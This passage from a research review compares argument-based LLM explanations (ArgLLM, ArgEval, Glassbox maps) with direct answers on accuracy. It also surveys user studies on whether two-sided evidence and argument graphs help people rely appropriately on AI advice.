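Without training, computing answers from arguments lowers accuracy by about five points on both datasets. Training the scorer closes the gap. On the balanced set, the best argumentative method reaches 67.7 percent, compared with 65.9 for direct fine-tuning. On AVeriTeC, it reaches 47.1 percent, compared with 48.5 for the best direct method. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so neither approach is clearly ahead.

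However, the two best argumentative results come from different scorers, and the scorer that does best on AVeriTeC gets only 59.0 percent on the balanced set. A user has to choose one scorer in advance. The scorer that did best on separate validation claims gets 67.7 and 46.0 percent, still about level with answering directly.

This success doesn't fully answer the objection. The scorer's input includes the claim as well as each argument, so it can learn to predict whether the claim is true and then give the arguments scores that produce that verdict. Information stored in the model would then affect the verdict through the argument scores, much as it does when an ArgLLM scores the claim, but less visibly. Adding the two penalties that keep scores consistent with argument quality reduced the best scorer's accuracy on the balanced set by nine points.

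Meaningful scores may not require a loss of accuracy. When Freedman and colleagues retrained the same scorer with quadratic energy instead of DF-QuAD, it reached 68.0 percent accuracy with the penalties and 68.1 percent without them. The scorer trained on Qwen's arguments did not show this pattern, and neither quadratic energy nor DF-QuAD was better overall.

Training the argument writer helped little. With prompted scores, it raised accuracy from 58.5 to 59.1 percent on the balanced set and from 40.6 to 42.6 percent on AVeriTeC. With the best scorer, the trained writer gave slightly lower results than the untrained one, perhaps because the scorer had learned from different arguments. Training the writer also took 11 to 19 hours on three high-end processors, while the main stage of training the scorer took 10 to 20 minutes.

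Training the scorer helped less with a second model, Gemma-4-E4B. The best trained scorer almost matched the direct answer on the balanced set, at 51.7 percent against 52.4 percent, but was four points behind on AVeriTeC.

None of these systems retrieves documents, which helps explain why even the best results on AVeriTeC are below 50 percent. ArgRAG does, and Zhu and colleagues report that it achieves strong accuracy on two fact-checking benchmarks, PubHealth and RAGuard.

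### Recommending treatments

ArgEval rates treatments for glioblastoma patients rather than judging whether claims are true or false. Dejl and colleagues compared ArgEval with the same language models reading the clinical guidelines and rating each treatment directly. *Label match* is the share of ratings that fall in the range allowed by the expert-informed label. *Ranking quality* measures how well the system orders treatments from most to least suitable, where 1 is a perfect order. Token counts measure how much text the models generated for the whole test.

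| System | Label match | Ranking quality | Output tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, direct | 87.8% | 0.958 | 6.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, eight ArgEval variants | 44–85% | 0.851–0.965 | 0.6–2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 86.3% | 0.953 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, eight ArgEval variants | 63–88% | 0.896–0.978 | 0.6–1.7 |

The best variants match or beat the direct ratings on at least one measure. They also need only a fraction of the computation, because ArgEval reuses its general graphs. But results differ enormously between variants, and someone without labelled cases would not know which to choose.

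In the case study, correcting a single case brought the gpt-oss-20b variant level with the direct ratings on label match and raised its ranking quality from 0.965 to 0.978. A fairer comparison would also let the researchers correct the direct model, for instance by adding a sentence about tumours in the thalamus to its prompt.

Ranking quality is a better guide than label match, which has a flaw that favours some variants. The allowed ranges are 0.5 to 1 for "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 for "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 for "not recommended". If the endpoints count, as the wording suggests, a score of exactly 0.5 matches every label. An ArgEval variant with a neutral starting score gives exactly 0.5 to any treatment for which no argument applies to the patient.

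Starting from the model's own score for a treatment does not always improve ranking quality. With Qwen3-30B, ArgEval variants that started from this score averaged 0.908, compared with 0.967 for those that started from 0.5. With gpt-oss-20b, the starting score made almost no difference. In ArgEval, the model scores a treatment before it is given the patient's details, and a treatment that is good in general may be wrong for an 85-year-old. The score is more informative in claim checking, where the model rates the same claim it has to judge, so the score already contains its answer.

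Dejl and colleagues also tested an adapted ArgLLM that writes a new graph for every patient and treatment. All eight versions ranked treatments better than the direct ratings did, with scores of 0.963 to 0.982, although their label match was slightly lower. They needed three to five times as many output tokens as the direct method. Arguments can therefore improve rankings, but they require many more output tokens unless the system can reuse them.

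### Maps that accompany an answer

Glassbox reports the most recent figures, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Nowak and colleagues switched off the judges and compared answers accompanied by a map with ordinary chain of thought. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of a short text, HLE consists of expert-level academic questions, and StrategyQA is the source of StrategyClaim.

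| Test | DeepSeek, chain of thought | DeepSeek, QBAF map | Claude, chain of thought | Claude, QBAF map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 90.0% | 91.4% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 20.2% | 19.7% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| StrategyQA | 84.6% | 79.5% | 84.6% | 82.8% |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that maps cause no systematic loss. The figures support this except on StrategyQA, where the QBAF map lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by about five points. On the same questions, DeepSeek scored 84.0 percent with a map of logical formulas and 85.5 percent with a Bayesian map. A list of points for and against may be less suited to questions that need a chain of deductions. The seven older models also lost the most accuracy on StrategyClaim when their answers were computed from arguments alone.

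These results show that drawing a map usually does little harm to accuracy. Glassbox does not compute its answers from its maps, so the results don't measure how much accuracy would be lost if it did.

### Stronger models

There is no known test of computing answers from arguments with a current frontier model. The closest evidence covers only one component, classifying arguments. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified arguments from online debate sites with 86 to 96 percent accuracy, depending on the site and the prompt. This suggests that strong models would correctly identify most attacks and supports, but not that the scores they assign would lead to the right answer.

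A better model could widen or narrow the accuracy gap. A neutral starting score discards more information when the model has learned more, as the drops for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini suggest. But a better model also writes and scores arguments better, so its arguments should capture more of that information. The existing studies don't show which effect is larger, because the evidence that training closes the gap comes from models with about eight billion parameters or fewer, and the GPT-4o test used scores produced without such training, on a single dataset.

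The datasets also favour the direct answer because a well-informed model can often recall a claim's label, which leaves little for arguments to add. Many decisions that people would want to contest, such as whether to lend to a particular applicant, have no answer to recall. Arguments did comparatively well on the treatment rankings, which are the closest test of such decisions.

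## Whether people decide better with evidence on both sides

A person can decide badly even when a system's answer is accurate and its explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses *utility* to mean how far an explanation helps its user reach a goal, and treats it as separate from faithfulness. Evaluative AI, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, rests on a claim about utility. Miller argues that people weigh options better when they are given evidence on both sides and no recommendation. Two experiments from 2024 tested this claim and reached opposite conclusions.

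### How to measure a good decision

*Accuracy* is the share of decisions that are right, and it hides how people used the AI. Suppose an AI is right about eight of ten loan applicants. One officer follows it every time and gets eight right. Another overrules it on the two applicants it misjudged, but also on two it judged correctly, and gets eight right as well. Over-reliance ($O$) and under-reliance ($U$), measured as in *From Text to Trust* (2025), tell the officers apart:

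$$O = \frac{\text{cases where the AI is wrong and the person agrees}}{\text{cases where the AI is wrong}}, \qquad U = \frac{\text{cases where the AI is right and the person disagrees}}{\text{cases where the AI is right}}.$$

The obedient officer has an over-reliance of 100 percent and an under-reliance of 0. The sceptical officer has 0 and 25 percent. For yes-or-no decisions, the two measures and the AI's own accuracy $a$ determine the person's accuracy:

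$$\text{accuracy} = a\,(1-U) + (1-a)\,(1-O).$$

Researchers often judge stated probabilities by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A loan officer who gives an applicant a 90 percent chance of repaying scores 0.01 if the applicant repays and 0.81 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

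Agreement with the AI is a poor measure because people can agree with it by coincidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions that most of a pilot group had got wrong. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 78 percent of its wrong answers and 67 percent of its right ones. Many would probably have made the same wrong guess without the AI.

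To tell whether AI advice changed a person's decision or only matched it, researchers can ask for a decision first, then show the advice and let the person revise. They can then count how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used such a procedure. Neither of the 2024 experiments on evaluative AI used one.

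Stated trust is also no substitute for measuring how well people decide. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can trust a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanation of an AI-generated answer trusted the AI more but were worse at detecting its errors.

### House prices: fewer copied mistakes

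In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six features of each house, such as age and location, and divided 100 points among the three price classes. They also saw a bar chart of evidence from a simple statistical model. Each bar showed a feature's *weight of evidence*, which compares how likely the feature's value is in one price class with how likely it is in the others. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same chart but wasn't told which class it was about. The third, the evaluative group, saw no prediction but could view the evidence for and against all three classes.

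| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Total time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Showing people evidence for all options, rather than a recommendation, improved their Brier score (effect size *r* = 0.20) and greatly reduced over-reliance (*r* = 0.45), but slightly increased under-reliance (*r* = 0.25). By convention, an *r* of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

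Over-reliance was almost the same in the two groups that saw no recommendation, so hiding the prediction probably caused most of the drop. Labelled evidence for every class reduced under-reliance, which was high in the group that had to guess what its chart was about. No group saw a recommendation together with evidence for all three classes, so the experiment can't show whether the extra evidence would have reduced over-reliance among people who also saw a recommendation.

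The Brier result is weaker than it looks, because a lower, and so better, score could mean only that people were less confident. Le and colleagues define the score by comparing a participant's stated likelihood with 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. With three classes, people can choose an answer that they consider only 40 percent likely. They then score 0.36 if they are right and 0.16 if they are wrong, so a wrong answer gets the better score. Someone who split the points almost evenly and picked a class at random would average about 0.22, better than any of the three groups.

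The reliance figures are better evidence that decisions improved. The paper's formula for over-reliance counts every case in which the model and the participant were both wrong, so the accuracy equation above applies. The researchers picked the houses so that the model was right about exactly half of them. That implies that participants' accuracy was 61 percent with evidence for all options, 54 percent with a recommendation and 52 percent with evidence for the hidden prediction.

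This gain depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. People given evidence for all options did 20.6 points better than people given a recommendation when the model was wrong, and 6.6 points worse when it was right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, the two groups would do equally well when the model was right about 76 percent of the time. Above that, people given a recommendation would do better.

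In a second experiment, 95 other people also explained each choice in writing. For ten of the 12 houses, those with evidence for all options cited the evidence more often than the other groups did. Some also noticed when two classes had similar support. For one house, all the evidence favoured "medium", and every participant chose it, including those given no recommendation, but the house belonged in the "high" class.

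### Incomes: no gain

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, registered his hypotheses before collecting any data. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four real people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. A logistic regression made the recommendations, and SHAP sorted the characteristics into evidence for and against.

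| Help from the AI | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on both sides | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

People who could open the evidence on request had the worst average, although Kornowicz had predicted that they would decide best. The differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154 after correction for multiple tests), but evaluative AI may still have had an effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for its effect compared with no AI, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from about 0.01 better to 0.07 worse, so a large benefit in this setting is unlikely.

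Of the 91 people who could request evidence, 57 (62.6 percent) opened both sides for all four cases, usually opening one within seconds of the other. Kornowicz concludes that engagement was superficial. The clicks alone don't establish this, since nobody knows how carefully people read what they opened.

His other evidence is what participants wrote about their decisions. Without AI, 92 percent mentioned at least one of the characteristics, and the average number mentioned was 3.1. With evidence on request, the figures were 55 percent and 1.6. He suspects that people let the AI do part of their thinking. But these participants could also write about the AI, and about half of them did.

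### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 3 | 2 |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| Features | 6 | 20 |
| Evidence at the start | One class shown, menu for the others | None until the user clicks |
| Format | Bar charts | Bar charts and text |
| Bonus | £2 for at least 9 right answers | Up to £6, depending on the Brier score |
| AI's accuracy on the cases | 50% | 75% |
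| Group without AI | No | Yes |

The AI's accuracy may matter most. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 people from whom he drew the cases, or 75 percent. The house-price figures imply that a recommendation and evidence for all options would make no difference relative to each other at 76 percent accuracy. The tasks differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it shows that the two results are less contradictory than they seem.

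There was also little room for improvement. Kornowicz's model had a Brier score of 0.178, against 0.200 for people working alone, and 44 percent of those people beat it. Copying the model exactly would have improved a participant's score by only 0.022 on average. Le and colleagues had no group without AI, so their experiment doesn't show whether any of the three displays helped people decide better than they would have alone.

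Showing the evidence immediately may also have helped. The closest match to the house-price comparison is between Kornowicz's two groups that saw the evidence immediately. They scored 0.185 without a recommendation and 0.201 with one, so leaving it out was again slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. People who had to click for the same evidence scored 0.230, which suggests that requiring a click did some harm. But the overall test was not significant, so this remains a guess that a new experiment would have to check.

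With only two options, evidence against a high income is evidence for a low one, so someone who sees a recommendation and its evidence already has all the evidence for the alternative. With three price classes, showing all the options adds information that the recommendation group did not have.

The house-price experiment also had the advantage of more cases and fewer features. After three worked examples, its participants had 12 houses on which to learn to read the charts. Kornowicz's participants had only four cases, which makes averages noisier and a real effect harder to detect. They also had a lot to read, with 20 characteristics. For one man, the system listed nine points against a high income and eight in favour, including that he ate meat.

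The format and the bonus are less convincing explanations. Kornowicz added text because people in a pretest struggled to understand bar charts, and he offered far more money per case to make the stakes feel higher. Both changes should have helped people use the evidence, unless the text made the evidence too long.

Neither experiment used an argument graph. Each feature bore directly on an option, no feature attacked or supported another, and participants could not add an objection or change a score. The QBAF that Yin, Miller and colleagues propose for evaluative AI would include attack and support relations and let people challenge the evidence. The experiments tested two-sided evidence, so neither the gain nor the lack of one can be attributed to argumentation.

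### How much evidence people demand

Two people can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such differences among 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Simulated advice, written in advance by GPT-4, was right 70 percent of the time. Of the five groups, one had no AI, one explored evidence without a recommendation, and three got a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternatives.

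Overall accuracy, measured by the Brier score, did not differ significantly between the groups. People without a recommendation took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone. Benk and Miller then used *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people tell two situations apart from how much evidence they demand before saying yes. Let $H$ be the share of real themes that a person accepts and $F$ the share of absent themes that they wrongly accept. With $Z$ converting a share into units of the normal distribution, the two quantities are

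$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[Z(H) + Z(F)\big].$$

Someone who accepts 84 percent of real themes and 16 percent of absent ones has a sensitivity $d'$ of about 2 and a threshold $c$ of 0. Someone who accepts 50 percent of real themes and 2.3 percent of absent ones has the same sensitivity but a threshold of 1, so they miss many real themes and raise few false alarms.

Compared with no AI, the threshold was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an added explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploration tool. Without a recommendation, it was only 0.09 lower, which was not significant. The exploration tool did not undo the effect of the recommendation, which fits the house-price result, where over-reliance fell because the prediction was hidden.

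Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias, but whether it does harm depends on the task. They estimated the threshold without AI at 1.16, which is very cautious. If themes are present about half the time and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is near 0, and the recommendations moved people towards it. In a forensic investigation, where a false alarm may lead to an innocent person being accused, the same shift would be dangerous. The tests also compare each AI group only with the group without AI, and the shifts of 0.09 and 0.19 are close.

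### What a one-sided explanation does

Most AI explanations give reasons only for the AI's answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested such explanations on 320 people, who predicted either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o. Three quarters also saw its case for that prediction, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

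The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did change how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), with the clearest increase coming from the neutral style. In an exploratory analysis, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. The extremely persuasive style slowed people down and raised reliance less than the neutral one, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing.

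Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with factual questions. Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised agreement with correct answers from 67 to 78 percent and with incorrect answers from 78 to 83 percent. Links to sources worked better, raising agreement with correct answers to 73 percent and lowering agreement with incorrect ones to 68 percent, although people clicked on a source in only about a quarter of cases. Wrong explanations also persuaded fewer people when they contradicted themselves. This partly supports showing people material that conflicts with the AI's answer, but none of these displays set out a case for the other side.

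Giving people more text about the evidence is not enough by itself to improve their decisions. In *From Text to Trust*, people predicted incomes or reoffending, and a language model's written analysis, shown in either of two ways, made no significant difference to their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

### When people can check the evidence themselves

An explanation can also describe the evidence against an AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared such explanations with ordinary ones in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could open on the same page. One group also read the reasons for the verdict. Another read why the AI was uncertain, in terms of which passages agreed or conflicted with each other or with the claim. Participants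 then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

People who read the uncertainty explanations followed the fewest of the AI's wrong verdicts, but they also followed the fewest correct ones, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they relied on the AI (p = 0.164). Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing. Both kinds of explanation made people less likely to open all the documents, so a written summary seems to partly replace checking.

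Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people judge the AI successfully whichever explanation they saw. That may be true, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. People could also choose more research without rejecting the verdict, so those who did so when the AI was right may simply have been careful.

Across the three groups, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues regard this as striking evidence of engagement, while Kornowicz interpreted almost the same rate as a sign of superficial engagement. In both experiments, participants could open the evidence with one click on the same page, which may explain why they did so far more often than Kim and colleagues' participants followed links to outside sources.

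*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) provides the missing comparison, also for fact-checking, on cases where the AI was not very confident. When people saw the AI's evidence alongside search results but not its judgement, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on cases the AI had got right. On cases it had got wrong, their accuracy went from 61.5 to 64.0 percent, which was not a significant change. No other form of help in the study improved decisions when the AI was right without harming them when it was wrong. Apart from the house-price experiment, this is the strongest support for withholding the AI's recommendation, though the study tested the AI's evidence in general and not a balanced case for each answer.

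Nearly all these results come from people without special knowledge of the task, as were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Miller intended evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions, which professionals usually make. Benk and Miller found that knowing more about the puzzles did not protect people from the shift in threshold, but their participants were all members of the public. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on a tutoring task. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, 66 percent of the tutors' decisions were also wrong, compared with 75.5 percent of the online participants'. When the AI's only explanation was written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

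## Whether argument graphs help people catch AI errors

The experiments on two-sided evidence used lists and charts, not argument graphs. A graph could help in a way a list can't, because a reader who finds a bad reason can see what depends on it. Nowak and colleagues cite studies in which argument maps improved students' comprehension and critical thinking. But a neat diagram could also make flawed reasoning look sound. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, tested this on 204 people and found that the effect depends on the kind of problem.

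### The same reasons as a graph or as text

Graphionale turns a language model's reasoning into an argument map. GPT-5.4 writes out premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion, and marks where one statement supports or opposes another. Wang and colleagues first showed a simpler version to ten people, who complained that its boxes of full sentences felt like "reading the text again". In the final version, each box therefore holds only a few words, and hovering over the box shows the full sentence. Readers can also collapse and reopen branches.

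In the experiment, one group saw these graphs and the other read the same content as text with headings and bullet points. Each person solved either verbal or visual puzzles. The verbal puzzles were logic problems, such as working out when somebody could have gone to a park or putting seven objects in order. In the visual puzzles, people had to find the figure that completed a pattern.

Everyone did 15 puzzles, five easy and ten hard. They gave a first answer, read the AI's reasoning, and then gave a final answer. In five of the puzzles (one easy and four hard), the AI's reasoning led to a wrong answer.

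The system did not give a recommendation separate from its reasoning. But the reasoning supported one answer and ended in a conclusion, so participants could usually tell what the AI's answer was. The experiment therefore tests ways of presenting an AI's case for its answer rather than evaluative AI.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the graphs contained errors for people to find. Two coders examined 180 graphs, 60 of which supported a wrong answer. Of these, 43 percent contained false or invented evidence, 50 percent drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, and 17 percent left out something essential. The graphs for correct answers had almost none of these faults.

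### Opposite results on verbal and visual puzzles

The table shows how the people who saw graphs differed from those who read text, in percentage points.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust: followed wrong reasoning | −14.4 | +11 |
| Error correction: answered correctly despite wrong reasoning | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Under-trust: rejected correct reasoning | +3 | +18.6 |
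| Appropriate trust: accepted correct or rejected wrong reasoning | +3 | −16.5 |

Wang and colleagues report the figures with decimals. The whole numbers follow from their statistical model, in which each interaction coefficient is a quarter of the difference between the two columns. For error correction, the coefficient is 0.090, and four times that is 0.36, or 36 points, which is the gap between +12.7 and −23.3. They do not report the three whole-number effects as significant.

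The graph helped people catch errors on verbal puzzles. The evidence is moderate for easy and hard puzzles combined (p = 0.033 for over-trust and 0.040 for error correction) and stronger for hard puzzles alone, where over-trust was 19.9 points lower and error correction 18.2 points higher (p = 0.002 for both).

Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no benefit on easy puzzles, but each participant saw only one easy puzzle with wrong reasoning. If their combined figures weight easy and hard puzzles equally, over-trust on the easy ones fell by about 9 points. That drop could be chance, or a real benefit that one puzzle per person was too few to detect.

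A third of the AI's answers were wrong, and the figures imply that people with graphs got only two or three more final answers right in every hundred. The benefit would shrink with a more accurate AI, because people would have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly reject. If the 3-point rise in under-trust is real, the graph would do more harm than good once the AI was wrong less than about one time in six. The rise may be due to chance, in which case the graph would still help a little.

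On visual puzzles the harm was much larger. People with graphs rejected more of the AI's correct reasoning and corrected fewer of its mistakes, which together imply about 20 fewer right answers per hundred. The graph made them worse at telling good reasoning from bad at both levels of difficulty.

For both kinds of puzzle, participants preferred the format that served them worse. On verbal puzzles, they rated the graph lower than text for satisfaction (by 0.76 points), usability (0.72) and how much they had learned (0.82). On visual puzzles, they rated it higher for satisfaction (0.74), engagement (0.99) and helpfulness (0.68). They found the graph more demanding than text on both.

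The comments suggest one reason for the low ratings on verbal puzzles. About 23 percent of the people who used graphs on these puzzles said their confidence in the design depended on whether the AI reasoned correctly, compared with 6 percent on visual puzzles. One wrote that after finding a mistake they no longer trusted the AI to give a correct answer. The graph had exposed the mistake, as intended, but the participant's opinion of the graph fell as a result.

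### People who enjoy thinking hard

Wang and colleagues used four questions to measure participants' *need for cognition*, or how inclined they are to put effort into thinking. On verbal puzzles, participants who scored above the median followed wrong reasoning 19.5 points less often with a graph than with text (p = 0.024). Those with lower scores showed no reliable difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that a graph helps only people who are willing to work through it.

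Their fuller analysis, which uses the whole range of scores and both kinds of puzzle, makes this less clear. With graphs, a higher need for cognition went with a larger fall in over-trust but also a larger rise in under-trust. Need for cognition had no significant effect on error correction or appropriate trust. The graph may have made reflective people more sceptical of everything the AI wrote, including what was correct. This would resemble the shift in threshold that Benk and Miller found, but in the opposite direction, since the recommendations in their study made people more willing to say yes.

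If the finding holds, it limits where graphs would be useful. The people most likely to accept a wrong answer are probably those who don't examine the reasoning, and graphs did not reliably help people with a low need for cognition.

### Why the kind of problem might matter

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an older idea from cognitive science, that a diagram helps when its structure matches the problem's. In a logic puzzle, each box can hold one inference and each edge can show what it rests on, so a reader can check the inferences in order. A visual pattern has no such structure, so the reader has to turn shapes into statements, keep the picture in mind, and follow the graph at the same time.

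Participants' requests fit this account. On visual puzzles, they wanted colours and highlights on the picture itself, and 27 percent of those who had only text asked for something similar. Participants spent less time per puzzle with the graph (28.2 seconds) than with text (36.7 seconds). Wang and colleagues suspect that the graph gave them a feeling of understanding that replaced checking.

The experiment doesn't establish this account, because the two formats differed in more than their structure. The text showed every sentence at once, while the graph showed shortened labels and hid the rest until the reader hovered over a box. People who solved visual puzzles faster and less accurately may have seen less of the reasoning. Adding a third group that saw graphs with full sentences in the boxes would separate the effect of the edges from that of the shortening.

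The verbal puzzles also differ from the problems researchers usually propose argumentation for. Each puzzle has one answer that follows from the clues, whereas a lender or a doctor has to weigh conflicting considerations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out ambiguity and conflicts of values. They did not test whether graphs help people find errors in weighing, such as giving a missed payment too much importance.

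The graphs also showed no computed strengths, so participants saw something close to a BAF, not a QBAF. Strengths might help by showing readers which argument the conclusion depends on most. They might also do harm, because a claim with a strength of 0.75 looks like a recommendation, and recommendations increased over-reliance in the house-price experiment.

### Finding where two answers part

A reader can also check an AI's answer by comparing the reasoning for it with the reasoning for a different answer and looking for the step where they diverge. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs for this purpose. Four small open models each answer a question three times, giving 12 chains of thought. A larger model breaks each chain into steps, and the system merges steps that make the same claim.

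Each step $c$ then gets a weight. For a plain fact, the weight is the share of the 12 chains that state it. For any other step it is

$$W(c) = \alpha(c)\,\max_{h}\ \phi(h),$$

where $\alpha(c)$ is the share of chains that attest the step, $h$ ranges over the different sets of premises given for it, and $\phi(h)$ is the average weight of the premises in a set. Suppose 8 of the 12 chains attest a step, and its two sets of premises average 0.5 and 0.3. Its weight is then $0.67 \times 0.5$, or about 0.33. The system chooses the answer with the highest weight.

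These weights measure how often models repeat a step. They resemble argument strengths, but an attack cannot lower them. In one medical example, six chains included the false step of identifying a birth defect as an omphalocele, although the conclusion correctly named a different defect, gastroschisis. A reader who trusted the count of six would have accepted that false step. Parulekar and colleagues say that such support is corroboration, not verification.

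The graphs can still show exactly what to check. In a question about tax law, the chains split six to six. Both sides started from the same facts, but the losing side depended on a miscalculation of 28 percent of $33,217, which only two chains had made. A reader could check that calculation without reading all 12 chains.

Parulekar and colleagues tested whether people can use the graphs with 18 graduate students, who volunteered. Each worked on six questions about tax law, medicine or short stories, two in each of three formats:

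| Format | Correct answers | Median time per question | Median effort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs for the majority and minority answers | 82% | 3.4 min | 2.5 |
| Transcript of a debate between models | 79% | 4.4 min | 3 |
| All 12 chains of thought and a count of votes | 82% | 5.1 min | 4 |

The correct answers in the table are for identifying the main point behind the majority answer and the point where the two sides diverged, each from four options, not for judging whether the AI was right. Participants did about equally well in every format. The graphs required significantly less effort than the 12 chains (p = 0.015). They also took less time, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would prefer the graphs in future.

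Finding the point of disagreement is a useful step towards catching an error, but a person can find it and still side with the wrong answer. The majority answer was wrong for half of the questions, so the same design could have shown whether participants noticed if the researchers had asked them to judge that answer.

The time saved may also come from reading less. The graphs replaced 12 full chains with two short lines of reasoning and a small diagram, and a plain-text summary of those two lines might have been just as quick to read. In Graphionale, where both formats had the same content, the graph saved no time on verbal puzzles.

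Shortening the chains can also mislead a reader looking for mistakes. When the same students compared a sample of extracted steps with the original chains, they judged 64 percent of the steps fully supported, 32 percent partly supported and 3 percent unsupported. The model that extracts the steps may therefore introduce errors into the graph or remove errors that were in the original reasoning.

### Liking and understanding an explanation

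Argumentation researchers ran user studies before either of these experiments, but with different measures. In *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations*, Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues (2021) varied the explanations a recommender system drew from its argument graph. Users generally preferred more information, but their tastes differed, so the researchers concluded that a recommender should let people adjust its explanations. That is sensible for choosing a film, but the study doesn't show that fuller explanations helped anyone notice a bad recommendation.

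*Effects of Argumentative Explanation Types on the Perception of Review-Based Recommendations* (Hernandez-Bocanegra, Donkers and Ziegler, 2020) also mainly measured preference. People preferred explanations that gave the percentages of other users who held an opinion to those that only briefly summarised opinions. Their ratings of an explanation's quality may also have depended on personal traits such as social awareness. Such ratings are weak evidence about people's judgement, because people in the Graphionale study preferred the format with which they made more mistakes.

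A healthcare study came closer by testing what people understood. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Several of the researchers work on argumentation, but the explanations were feature attributions, not argument graphs. The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, read descriptions of invented patients along with the algorithm's estimates.

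Some explanations used SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Others used Occlusion-1, which sets one feature to a healthy baseline and records how much the risk changes. This is similar to the removal method for arguments. Participants saw SHAP as a chart, and Occlusion-1 as either a chart or text. For one 65-year-old woman, the algorithm estimated a risk of 31.9 percent. Occlusion-1 attributed 30.8 percentage points of this to difficulty in swallowing and 28.7 to her age. These add up to far more than the whole risk because removing each feature separately counts their joint effect twice.

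Rago and colleagues measured three things:

- **How well people thought they understood.** On a scale from 0 to 10, members of the public gave the text version 6.55 and the SHAP chart 5.62. The Occlusion-1 chart got 5.49, so the advantage came from the text and not from the simpler method.
- **How far they trusted the explanation.** Both groups trusted Occlusion-1 about 0.4 points more than SHAP, but the public favoured the text version and the students favoured the chart.
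- **What they actually understood.** Participants had to choose the correct meaning of the percentages from four options. Neither method did significantly better than the other, and only the medical students reading Occlusion-1 did reliably better than guessing.

People therefore felt they understood the text version better, but there was no sign that they did. Rago and colleagues suggest that the test may have been too hard to detect a difference. They also cite an earlier study of intensive care doctors that found no correlation between how well the doctors said they understood an explanation and how much it affected their decisions.

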